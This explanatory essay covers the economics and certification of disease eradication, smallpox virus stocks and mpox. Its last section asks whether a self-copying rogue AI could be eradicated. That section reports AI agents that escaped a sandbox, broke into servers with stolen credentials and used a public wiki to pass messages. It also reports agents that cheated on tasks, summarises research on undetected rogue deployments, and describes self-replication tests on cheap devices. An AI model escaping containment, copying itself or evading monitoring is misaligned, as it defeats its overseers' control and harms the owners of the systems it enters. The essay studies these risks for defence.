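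A high cost per case is a poor reason to stop an eradication campaign. Spending $500 million on the last ten cases works out to $50 million each, but if it ends a yearly loss of $300 million, it pays for itself in less than two years. Planners should compare the cost of finishing with all the future costs that finishing would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it works.

### The problem of the least willing country

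One country can prevent eradication, however well the others do. Barrett analyses this with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. If eradication's global costs exceed its benefits, no country has reason to pursue it. If every country gains from eliminating the disease on its own, all of them will. Cases between these extremes are harder.

Suppose that ten countries share the yearly loss of $300 million equally, so that eradication would be worth $1 billion to each. Nine have eliminated the disease but have to keep vaccinating against imported cases. If the tenth can eliminate it for $800 million, it has an interest in doing so, because that would complete eradication and let it stop vaccinating too. It would not have done this if the other nine still had the disease, since travellers would have kept bringing it back. Barrett calls this a coordination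 game, in which each country needs only an assurance that the rest will do their part.

If elimination cost the tenth country $1.5 billion, that country would lose $500 million by going ahead, although the other nine would gain $9 billion between them. The others' success may also have made it less willing to act, because fewer infections now arrive from abroad. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country's self-interest leads to a worse result for the group. *Global Disease Eradication* shows that such cases can arise even when the benefits to the world far exceed the costs.

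No international body can force the tenth country to act. WHO can adopt regulations to prevent the international spread of disease, but Barrett found that it had used this power only twice by 2004 and could not punish a country that ignored the regulations. The other nine countries can instead pay the tenth to act. In the example, any payment between $500 million and $9 billion would leave all ten better off.

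Self-interest should have been enough to get smallpox eradication funded. Ending vaccination was worth about $5 billion to the United States, 50 times the entire international contribution, so the country would have gained even if it had paid that contribution alone. Yet Barrett (2007) acknowledges in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that raising money was difficult, contrary to what theory predicted. He had earlier suggested that each donor hoped others would contribute and thought it fair to share the bill. The savings were also spread across so many people within each country that no group lobbied hard for them. In the polio campaign, by contrast, the service organisation Rotary International gave money and pressed governments to contribute.

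Paying a country to eliminate a disease works only if cost is the obstacle. India would have gained from eliminating smallpox and had tried to, but it lacked the organisation and a workable strategy. It therefore needed technical help as well as money.

Distrust was the obstacle in the northern Nigerian state of Kano, where local leaders claimed that polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and sterility drugs, and refused to take part in a national immunisation day. Polio then spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run special vaccination programmes across an area with more than 300 million people. WHO eventually persuaded the leaders to rejoin. One state had endangered a campaign on which the world had spent more than $3 billion, and paying Nigeria's government more would not have dispelled the rumour.

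When one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to control it themselves. A rich country that has already eliminated measles gains little directly from paying for measles control abroad, so its contribution is essentially aid, whereas it can expect a return from paying for eradication. Barrett therefore thinks countries may sometimes cooperate more readily on eradication than on control, even though eradication is harder to achieve.

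### What a failed campaign costs

A failed campaign can make later work harder, but the basic example counts only the money the campaign loses. According to the Center for Global Development, the malaria campaign's troubles threatened WHO's credibility in the early 1960s, just as the smallpox programme needed support.

People can also lose immunity, as critics of the malaria campaign warned in 1955. Similarly, if a vaccination campaign is abandoned and vaccination falls, people it had protected from infection may catch the disease for the first time as adults, when some diseases are more severe.

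A campaign that stops short of zero may also leave behind resistant parasites and mosquitoes. Chen, Cooney and colleagues argue in *The Lancet Commission on malaria eradication* (2018) that if the world aims for anything less than eradication, parasites and mosquitoes will become increasingly resistant and the effort will have to continue indefinitely. They are right that permanent control requires a continuing supply of new drugs and insecticides. But a failed eradication campaign would need them too, possibly sooner, so resistance favours eradication only when the chance of success is good.

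### Should malaria eradication have a date?

In 2019 two expert groups gave conflicting advice on malaria within weeks of each other. One was a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*. In its report, *Malaria eradication within a generation*, Feachem, Chen and colleagues (2019) called eradication by 2050 "a bold but attainable goal", and a necessary one. They wanted to eliminate malaria everywhere outside Africa by 2030. According to Health Policy Watch's *Malaria eradication feasible by 2050 says new Lancet Commission report*, their plan needed $2 billion a year on top of the roughly $4.3 billion the world was already spending.

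WHO's advisory group supported the goal of eradicating malaria but refused to set a date, for reasons given in WHO's *Malaria eradication* (2020). The group's most optimistic projection assumed that people at risk received the best existing protection and treatment, and Africa still had 11 million cases in 2050. The group concluded that nobody could yet write a reliable plan or estimate a price. It considered the economic case strong only if the chance of success was high, and warned that another failure could set back eradication for decades. Its members included Barrett and Richard Feachem, who also co-chaired the Lancet Commission. One member disagreed that it was too early for a deadline.

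The two groups' forecasts differed less than their conclusions. The Commission also projected that, even with better use of existing methods, malaria would persist at low levels in 2050 in a belt across Africa from Senegal to Mozambique. It expected better management and new drugs, insecticides and mosquito controls to eliminate the remaining malaria. WHO's group wanted to develop the new tools before promising a date.

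The Commission's plan would cost an extra $2 billion a year from 2019 to 2050, or about $40 billion in 2019 money at a discount rate of 3 per cent. If it succeeded, it would end annual spending of $4.3 billion from 2050 onwards, a saving worth about $57 billion at the same rate. Under the decision rule, the plan would need roughly a 70 per cent chance of success if saved spending were its only benefit. Counting the deaths and illness it prevented would lower that figure a great deal, so the case for eradicating malaria depends mainly on the health benefits.

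Much of that health benefit does not require eradication. WHO's group cited an estimate that extending existing measures to 90 per cent of people in 29 badly affected countries would cost $34 billion between 2016 and 2030, prevent 2 billion cases and 4 million deaths, and add $283 billion to those countries' economies. Governments could justify this spending even if they never expected to eradicate malaria, so the case for eradication has to rest on its additional benefits.

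Waiting can also be worthwhile if it improves the odds. In the invented example, an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected gain of zero. If ten years of research raised the chance to 60 per cent, the later attempt would have an expected gain of $3 billion, worth about $2.2 billion today. This supports the position of WHO's group, but only if the research happens. Supporters of a date can reply that without a deadline, governments may not pay for the research or the extra control. But the malaria campaign of the 1950s is a warning about relying on deadlines. *Researchers' perceptions of malaria eradication* recounts that President Eisenhower told Congress in 1957 that the world could expect to eradicate malaria in five years.

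After the two groups reported, Gaye (2019) argued in *There should be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication* that it was unethical to go on watching so many children die, and that treating eradication as a vision could speed up progress. He also favoured advancing step by step through countries and regions, which is close to what WHO's group recommended. *What Africa can do to accelerate and sustain progress against malaria* later found no consensus on whether eradication was possible or whether the present generation should pursue it. It cited estimated returns of 40:1 worldwide from eliminating malaria, but that ratio helps in choosing a policy only when combined with an estimate of the chance of success.

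Some African countries and the African Union have set their own target dates for elimination. The Commission's 2030 target for the rest of the world looks unlikely to be met, since an estimated 17 million cases occurred outside Africa in 2024.

### Does eradication take money from basic care?

John (2019) argues in *Should there be a World Health Assembly resolution for malaria eradication?* that such a resolution would distract every country that has malaria. He regards persistent malaria as a sign of weak public health services, and would rather strengthen those services and eliminate the disease country by country. That would bring other health benefits even if malaria were never eradicated worldwide.

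The evidence is mixed on whether eradication campaigns strengthen or weaken basic health care. Miller and colleagues report that smallpox eradication gave many governments the confidence to start routine childhood immunisation. Other studies found that vaccination programmes had harmed primary health services. In some poor countries, the polio campaign reached children but failed to give them measles vaccine in time, although that vaccine would have saved many more lives. The effect depends partly on whether campaign staff deliver other services on the same visits.

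The source of the money matters too. If a health ministry pays for eradication by closing clinics, people lose the health those clinics would have provided, as in the last row of the table above. If a rich country contributes because it expects to save on its own vaccinations, that money might never have gone to clinics anyway. But extra money does not immediately create more nurses. Brilliant's estimate of what smallpox eradication cost India, about $17 million a year, includes the work that health staff would otherwise have done. He put the benefit at $150 million a year, so eradication was still a good investment for India. A malaria campaign would need its own estimate, because it would take up health workers' time for decades in countries that have far too few of them.

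## What risks remain after eradication?

Countries could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox only if the virus was gone, and many health officials were unlikely to take WHO's word for it. *The Certification of Eradication*, another chapter of WHO's official history, describes how the campaign's staff tried to convince them. After they succeeded, laboratories still held the virus, and each year without vaccination left more people without immunity.

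### Two years without a case

In 1967 WHO experts decided that a country with active surveillance should go at least two years without a case before being declared free of smallpox. They adopted the figure without much discussion, and the official history calls it arbitrary, but it proved more than long enough. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found outbreaks after officials thought transmission had ended, the last one 34 weeks later.

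The countries that eliminated smallpox last had to keep searching for two years after their last known case. Where the severe form had been common, teams examined children's faces, because about 70 per cent of survivors in Asia kept visible pockmarks. If no child born since the last known case had them, transmission had probably stopped when officials thought it had. A team that found no pockmarks even on older children had probably not looked properly.

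The mild form of smallpox left such scars on only 7 per cent of patients in Somalia, so staff there looked for chickenpox instead, reasoning that a system that could find most chickenpox cases would also find smallpox. Laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested more than 4,200 samples a year from around the world in 1978 and 1979, and none contained smallpox.

In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person who reported a confirmed case of smallpox caught from another person. Reports arrived from several countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody ever collected the reward. Staff also used the reward to check the searches. They asked villagers whether they had heard of it and how much it was. Because the amount had changed over time, the answers showed how recently a search team had visited.

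WHO had an obvious interest in the result, so it asked outside scientists to judge the evidence. The first international commission, which visited South America in 1973, did this badly. Its chairman was Brazil's own secretary of public health, it examined the records superficially, and it recommended that the continent continue routine vaccination. The next year, WHO's commission for Indonesia included members from Australia and Malaysia, which would have been at risk if the commission made a mistake. Both arrived doubtful, and one thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. WHO's staff welcomed this, because other countries would be more likely to believe a commission that had persuaded its own sceptics.

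By the end of 1979, commissions had certified 63 countries free of smallpox and WHO had checked another 16 by other means. The rest signed declarations that they had had no cases for two years. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. Four years later WHO learned of outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, caused by people who still practised variolation, an old method of immunisation with smallpox virus itself. The outbreaks were long over and did not affect the conclusion, but the experts had certified the world's most populous country without knowing about them.

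### What an empty search proves

A search that finds no cases is good evidence of absence only if it would probably have found one had any existed. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* makes calculating that probability the central step in showing that a parasite is gone.

Suppose there is an even chance that one chain of infection survives in a country. *Utility of surveillance data for planning for dengue elimination in Yogyakarta, Indonesia* starts from the same figure to represent having no information either way. Let *s* be the chance that surveillance would find the chain in any six months. After *n* such periods without a case, the chance that the chain is still there is:

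(1 − *s*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *s*)ⁿ)

| Chance of finding the chain in six months | Chance it survives after 6 months without a case | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 29% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Two years without a case is therefore close to proof that transmission has stopped in a country with excellent surveillance, but weak evidence in one with poor surveillance. The example leaves out chains of transmission that die out by themselves, which would lower these figures, and new infections from abroad, which would raise them.

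It also assumes that every period offers a new chance of finding the chain. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the chain is somewhere no searcher goes, the result can never fall below about 5 per cent, however long the search continues. For this reason, the commissions chose to visit the areas with the worst records, and WHO kept up the independent checks on searchers that had begun in India.

Smallpox was a favourable case because a chain of infection could not last two years without producing many visible patients. With a little over two weeks between generations, the chain would need at least 45 cases. If each case had only a 10 per cent chance of being noticed by officials, the chance of missing them all would be less than 1 per cent. The commission for western Africa used similar reasoning. Searches there had largely lapsed, but six years had passed since the last case, and the same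 health services had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within a year.

Confirming that transmission has stopped takes longer for other diseases. For polio, a modelling study described in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* found that it could take up to three years without a case to be 95 per cent confident, even with perfect surveillance for paralysis. The end of leprosy transmission is even harder to confirm. One proposed milestone is five years without a locally acquired case in a child, but in simulations by *A modelling analysis of a new multi-stage pathway*, 96 per cent of populations reached it before transmission had ended, typically 11 years too early.

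### The Birmingham case

On 28 July 1978 WHO warned in its weekly bulletin that laboratories were the only possible source of smallpox left. At least 76 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s, and at least 14 still did. Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, probably caught smallpox that week. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory.

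According to the *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), Parker fell ill on 11 August and four or five days later developed a rash, which a doctor thought was a drug reaction. Another doctor sent her to hospital on 24 August, and Henry Bedson identified the virus that night. Bedson headed the laboratory it had probably come from, and had earlier served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan free of smallpox. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught smallpox, but she had been vaccinated on the day of the diagnosis and recovered.

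Health officials traced, vaccinated and isolated Parker's contacts. According to the BBC's *How smallpox claimed its final victim*, these included the hospital chaplain and a man who had come to repair a bedpan washer. Nobody else caught the disease.

Shooter's team had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, and thought it had most probably travelled through a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. The university disputed much of this. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university without publishing their reasons. In its foreword to the report, the government wrote that the route remained unexplained.

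An earlier outbreak, in 1966, infected 73 people in the English Midlands with the mild form of smallpox. The first was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio. The laboratory was handling that form on open benches at the time. Officials assumed the infection had come from overseas, and Shooter found no sign of a formal inquiry into its source. Two outside experts inspected the laboratory afterwards and were satisfied with its safety measures. In 1973 another laboratory infection, in London, led to two deaths.

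None of this contradicted the 1980 declaration, because WHO had defined eradication as the end of the disease in people rather than the extinction of the virus. According to the official history, WHO could check for the disease but could never have enforced the destruction of every laboratory sample of the virus.

### Two official stocks and some forgotten vials

Only two laboratories now have WHO's permission to hold live smallpox virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one at VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO is supposed to inspect both every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists visits to Russia in November 2025 and to Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction.

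The United States had left WHO by then, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced in January. The inspection is reassuring about the laboratory's safety and American cooperation so far, but WHO has little power to insist on the next inspection.

Inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. In June 2014 staff at another American facility found 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox virus or suspected of containing it. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that six contained virus that could still grow, including one previously unknown strain. Scientists sequenced the samples and then destroyed them in front of witnesses. The vials had survived for decades in a country with strong reasons to look for them, so others may well exist elsewhere.

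### Should the world destroy its remaining smallpox virus?

The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. In 1996 it set a date, subject to confirmation. In 1999 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research, and in 2002 it authorised "further, temporary, retention". In 2011 it reaffirmed that the virus should eventually be destroyed, but set no date. Its latest decision, in 2024, endorsed keeping the virus, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

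The People's Health Movement, an international network of health activists, wants the remaining stocks of smallpox virus destroyed. It argues that the two laboratories holding them still carry some risk, because inspectors keep suggesting improvements. The Birmingham outbreak partly supports this argument, because experts had approved the laboratory there too. But that laboratory's safety measures were far weaker than those of a modern maximum-containment laboratory.

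Supporters of keeping the virus say that researchers still need it to develop and test treatments. In 2018 most members of WHO's advisory committee thought that vaccine research did not need live virus, except in studies already approved. They disagreed about whether work on diagnostic tests needed it, but most thought that developing antiviral drugs still did. American regulators had just approved the first drug for smallpox, tecovirimat, and the committee wanted another that worked differently.

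WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2024) reports that the smallpox drug tecovirimat stopped working in a small number of patients who took it for a long time for mpox, a related disease. Most had weak immune systems. A Russian drug approved in 2022 works in a similar way, so a virus resistant to one might also resist the other. A third drug has safety problems.

The research is needed, but its goals keep expanding. In 2023 the committee also asked for new vaccines, rapid tests and drug combinations, and concluded that live smallpox virus was still essential. Some improvement will always be possible, so unless the Assembly decides in advance what would be enough, "temporary" retention of the virus could last forever.

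### Rebuilding a virus from its DNA sequence

Destroying the known stocks of smallpox would no longer guarantee that the virus was beyond recovery. Its genetic sequence is public, and researchers have shown that they can make a related virus, horsepox, from synthetic DNA without having a sample of it. They told WHO's committee in 2016 and published the work in January 2018. Previously, smallpox could have returned only from a forgotten sample once the known stocks were gone. Similarly, shutting down an AI system does not remove stored copies of its weights.

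The stocks of smallpox virus are now only one possible source of the virus, which weakens the case for destroying them and makes vaccines and drugs more valuable. It also weakens part of the case for keeping them, because destroying the stocks would not permanently prevent research if the world later had an overwhelming need for it. The remaining question is whether research with the stocks reduces the danger from other sources by more than the stocks add to the overall danger. Nobody has published reliable probabilities for either.

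WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to make live smallpox virus from DNA and bar all laboratories except the two repositories from holding more than 20 per cent of its genome. They have legal force only where governments write them into national law. The committee has also recommended sequencing the remaining samples and publishing the results. WHO staff acknowledge that the new technology brings risks as well as benefits.

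### The cost of stopping vaccination

Most people under about 45 have never had a smallpox vaccination, and protection has faded in many who are older. A released virus would therefore spread more easily now than in the 1970s. In the earlier example of a slow containment team, R0 was 5 and isolation prevented half of the remaining infections. To end that outbreak, the team would have to vaccinate about 35 per cent of contacts in time if 40 per cent of people were already immune, and about 63 per cent if nobody was.

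Doctors are also less likely to recognise the disease. Even in 1978, more than a week passed between Parker's rash and her diagnosis.

Governments have kept smallpox vaccine in reserve. In 2019 WHO estimated that the world had 600 to 700 million doses, less than one for every ten people. WHO itself held only a few million, and countries had promised it nearly 30 million more. These stocks are far too small for mass vaccination, but in an outbreak WHO plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and the workers who respond, much as the original campaign did.

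### Mpox

Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, formerly called monkeypox, which spreads from animals and between people. By 1978 doctors knew of only about 30 human infections, and experts thought the virus spread too poorly between people to sustain itself. Since 2005 the Democratic Republic of the Congo has reported thousands of suspected cases a year, and mpox re-emerged in Nigeria in 2017.

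Mpox began to spread rapidly around the world in May 2022, mainly through sexual contact between men. By late 2023 countries had confirmed more than 92,000 cases. That year doctors in the Congo also recorded sexual transmission of a more dangerous type of the virus. An upsurge in 2024 led WHO to declare a second international emergency, which it extended in June 2025 (WHO, *Fourth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee*, 2025).

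Falling immunity probably contributed to the 2022 outbreak, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because immunity had been falling for more than 40 years and the outbreak was sudden and concentrated in particular sexual networks. WHO's advisory committee also points to changes in the virus that suggest it is adapting to spread between people, and to the number of people whose immune systems are weakened by HIV or other conditions.

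*Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men* (2026) estimates that health services detected only about one in 33 infections in the population it studied. Current guidance treats three months without a locally acquired case as elimination. But if each infection causes 1.1 others on average, then after an outbreak of 25 reported cases and three months without a new one, the chance that transmission had stopped would be only 4.5 per cent.

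Mpox has so far caused much less harm than smallpox, which was still killing well over a million people a year in the 1960s. In an earlier count of the 2022 outbreak, the WHO recorded 112 deaths among about 87,000 cases, although the disease is deadlier in parts of Africa, where many cases go unconfirmed. Giving everybody the old smallpox vaccine again would also do harm. Of about 14 million people vaccinated in the United States in 1968, 8,024 had complications that needed medical attention and 238 went to hospital, according to the Center for Global Development. Health services can now offer safer vaccines to the people most at risk of mpox.

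## Could a rogue AI that copies itself be eradicated?

If a rogue AI exists only on its developer's machines, the developer can eradicate it by halting it and deleting its files. Once copies are running or stored elsewhere, nobody has a method that would reliably remove them all. The chance of eradicating it therefore depends largely on who holds the weights (the stored numbers that make up a trained model) and what hardware can run them.

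The largest models are the easiest to confine. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the most capable models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. But anyone can download smaller "open-weight" models, some with only a few billion parameters, and no company controls where they run.

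Even a single operator can delete only the copies it knows about. The American facility that found old smallpox vials in 2014 had lost track of them for decades. An AI company could lose track of a backup in the same way.

### Agents that reached the internet in 2026

Several AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, reached outside systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. According to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), they got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

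Anthropic also disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models also lacked the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models.

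Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. Sceptics object that these agents were working towards goals people had set. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, told Ortutay that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security. His objection fits Anthropic's case well, since its models had been told that the targets were simulated, but it fits the Hugging Face case less well because OpenAI's models had to get past a barrier meant to keep them in.

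An agent's purpose matters less for eradication than whether it leaves working copies behind, and the smallpox virus had no purpose. The companies disclosed break-ins and unauthorised messages, which fall far short of a lasting population of copies on other people's computers. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

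### Tools for removing an AI worldwide

The first of the three Dahlem indicators is an effective intervention. In November 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study of possible interventions. It considers an extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

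One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At full strength, the pulse would put about 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The only way to find out how much equipment would survive is to set off a real pulse.

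Each warhead would also produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. By the same arithmetic, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500.

The attack could cripple power grids and communications, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI then recovered from backups, people would have to fight it without much of their own computing and electricity. If the targets are a few known data centres, cutting their power would do far less damage.

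Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI could not spread further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

| Method | Main obstacle | What might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Have the largest network providers stop directing traffic | Nearly all would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States | Smaller and private networks |
| Shut down the root servers, which help computers find the numerical addresses behind website names | Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States | Most name lookups for about a day; any traffic that does not need names |
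| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables | Satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of industrial systems. Vermeer concludes that even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

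His third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Only this third option directly targets the copies, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work than the other two, although nobody has built such a system.

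The hunter would need to be capable enough to defeat an adaptable opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. For example, a kill switch would let people stop the hunter afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first. If nobody could stop the hunter, the world would have a second self-copying AI to remove. The polio campaign has a milder form of this problem, since its oral vaccine occasionally causes polio. The hunter could, however, use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find computing power on scattered devices.

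Vermeer finds that none of the tools he examines is likely to be reliable, and he recommends prevention, further research and planning with other countries before a crisis. The study is good evidence against a quick technical fix by one country, but weaker evidence that eradication is impossible, because it leaves out local measures such as isolating networks, which Vermeer expects to be critical to any overall strategy. Smallpox eradication would also have looked hopeless if one country had needed to achieve it alone within weeks.

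### Finding the copies

The second indicator, practical detection, is easiest to meet inside the company that runs the AI, because it owns the machines and can search them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether AI agents inside such companies could avoid being found and stopped. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

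METR found that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. But it found that they lacked the means to make the deployment highly robust against security and monitoring. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, concludes from this that such a deployment would not have survived a serious investigation. That is reassuring only if something prompts the company to investigate.

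An AI agent might take extra computing power simply to finish its work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. METR's agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Misra's objection is therefore only partly reassuring, because an agent pursuing an assigned task could still start copies that nobody had authorised.

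METR designed the process partly to keep the companies' cooperation. A company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, and could ask METR to remove private details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. It stands by its findings, but they cover February and March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

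In November 2024 METR had already published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, which considers AI systems spreading outside companies. Vermeer cites it as one of the scenarios in which an AI uses the internet to copy itself around the world and coordinate the copies. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, then tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to replication, which covered obtaining resources and model weights, installing copies and keeping them running. The models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

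Outside a company, no single organisation can search every machine. An AI that attacks a bank may leave evidence in the bank's records, much as smallpox left a rash. One that runs quietly on a device its owner never checks is more like a malaria infection without symptoms. A campaign that responded only to attacks would remove the active copies first, so the remaining copies would increasingly be the hardest to notice.

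Searchers might have an advantage that malaria workers lacked. If all the copies use the same weights, a method that recognises one stored copy should recognise the others, at least until somebody alters the weights. The weights are also bulky, taking up 26 to 52 gigabytes for a model with 26 billion parameters stored at one or two bytes each. But these advantages help only on machines that searchers are allowed to examine, and they help much less if many people lawfully use the same model.

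### Stored weights and public models

The third indicator is whether the agent depends on human hosts or can survive elsewhere. A rogue AI needs working hardware and electricity to act, but its weights can remain on a disconnected drive without either. Two years without a case was strong evidence that smallpox was gone, but a stored AI can survive without doing anything, so two years without activity would be very little evidence that none existed.

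A rogue AI running on a stolen copy of a company's private model has a limited reservoir at first, because the developer may hold the only lawful copies and few places have the hardware to run it. Investigators could start by searching large data centres. A rogue AI based on an open-weight model is much harder to eradicate, because many people may already have the same weights for legitimate reasons. Governments would struggle to find all these copies even if they were willing to ban them.

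Most people with copies of an open-weight model would not be running a rogue AI. But as long as the weights were available, somebody could combine them with similar software and instructions and start another outbreak. Deleting every rogue copy could therefore end an outbreak without meeting the definition of eradication, which requires that no copy can run again.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

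Copies of a small model could also survive on household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, argue that models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. They expect the number of infected devices to double over a period of days. That is slow for a computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines, but there would be no central point from which to shut the model off.

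They tested different parts of the process separately:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Could a model with 9 billion parameters get an AI running on unfamiliar hardware? | Yes, on 8 of 9 types | It tested one step of the process |
| Could cheap devices run a model with 26 billion parameters? | Yes, split across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each | It produced only 0.39 tokens a second |
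| Could a model copy an AI across eight cloud machines imitating Android devices? | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | The machines required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server |

A token is a word or part of a word. At 0.39 tokens a second, the TV boxes would need about 43 minutes to produce 1,000 tokens. A group of them could run a model, but it would take a long time to finish any complicated task.

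GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole copying process, and it is larger than models meant for cheap devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

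Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines were deliberately left open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline" (quoted by Nolan).

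The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, instead took the post as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

The critics are right that Anthropic did not demonstrate a self-sustaining AI on household devices. A separate server directed the copying test, and switching it off would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the server and say a real replicator would lack such a central weak point. They treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success because the machines required no login.

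But their claim is a forecast about what small models will soon be able to do, and tests showing that models can already perform the separate steps are relevant evidence for it. The tests are much weaker evidence about how many real devices such an AI could enter, because a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to get past whatever security those devices had.

### How quickly would defenders have to act?

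We can roughly calculate what eradication would require from the estimated doubling time. Suppose that the number of running copies doubles every three days when nobody removes any. Each copy then produces about 0.23 new ones a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). Multiplying this rate by the average number of days a copy survives gives the average number of new copies it produces, which corresponds to R0. The formula used for vaccination, 1 − 1/R0, gives the share of vulnerable devices that defenders would have to secure before the number of copies began to fall.

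| Average time before a copy is removed | New copies per copy | Vulnerable devices that must be secured |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.9 | None |
| 10 days | 2.3 | 57% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 86% |
| 300 days | 69 | 99% |

If defenders usually found and removed copies within four days, the outbreak would die out even if they secured no other devices. If removal usually took 30 days, stopping the outbreak would be about as demanding as vaccinating against smallpox. At 300 days, it would be closer to stopping malaria in places with intense transmission.

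These figures assume that copies spread at a steady rate and that every vulnerable device is equally easy to reach. They also rely on the average time a copy survives, which a few neglected devices could raise considerably. If defenders removed 95 per cent of copies within two days but the other 5 per cent survived for 300 days, the average would be about 17 days, and each copy would produce nearly four others. Removing most copies quickly would not make up for failing to reach the rest, just as spraying indoors could not make up for mosquitoes that rested outdoors.

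An AI that copied itself more slowly would be much easier to stop. If the number of copies doubled every six days, defenders would have nearly nine days to remove the average copy before it produced another. Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number would double in a matter of days is partly good news, if somebody detects the outbreak early. With no response, a single copy doubling every three days would become about 1,000 copies after 30 days and about a million after 60.

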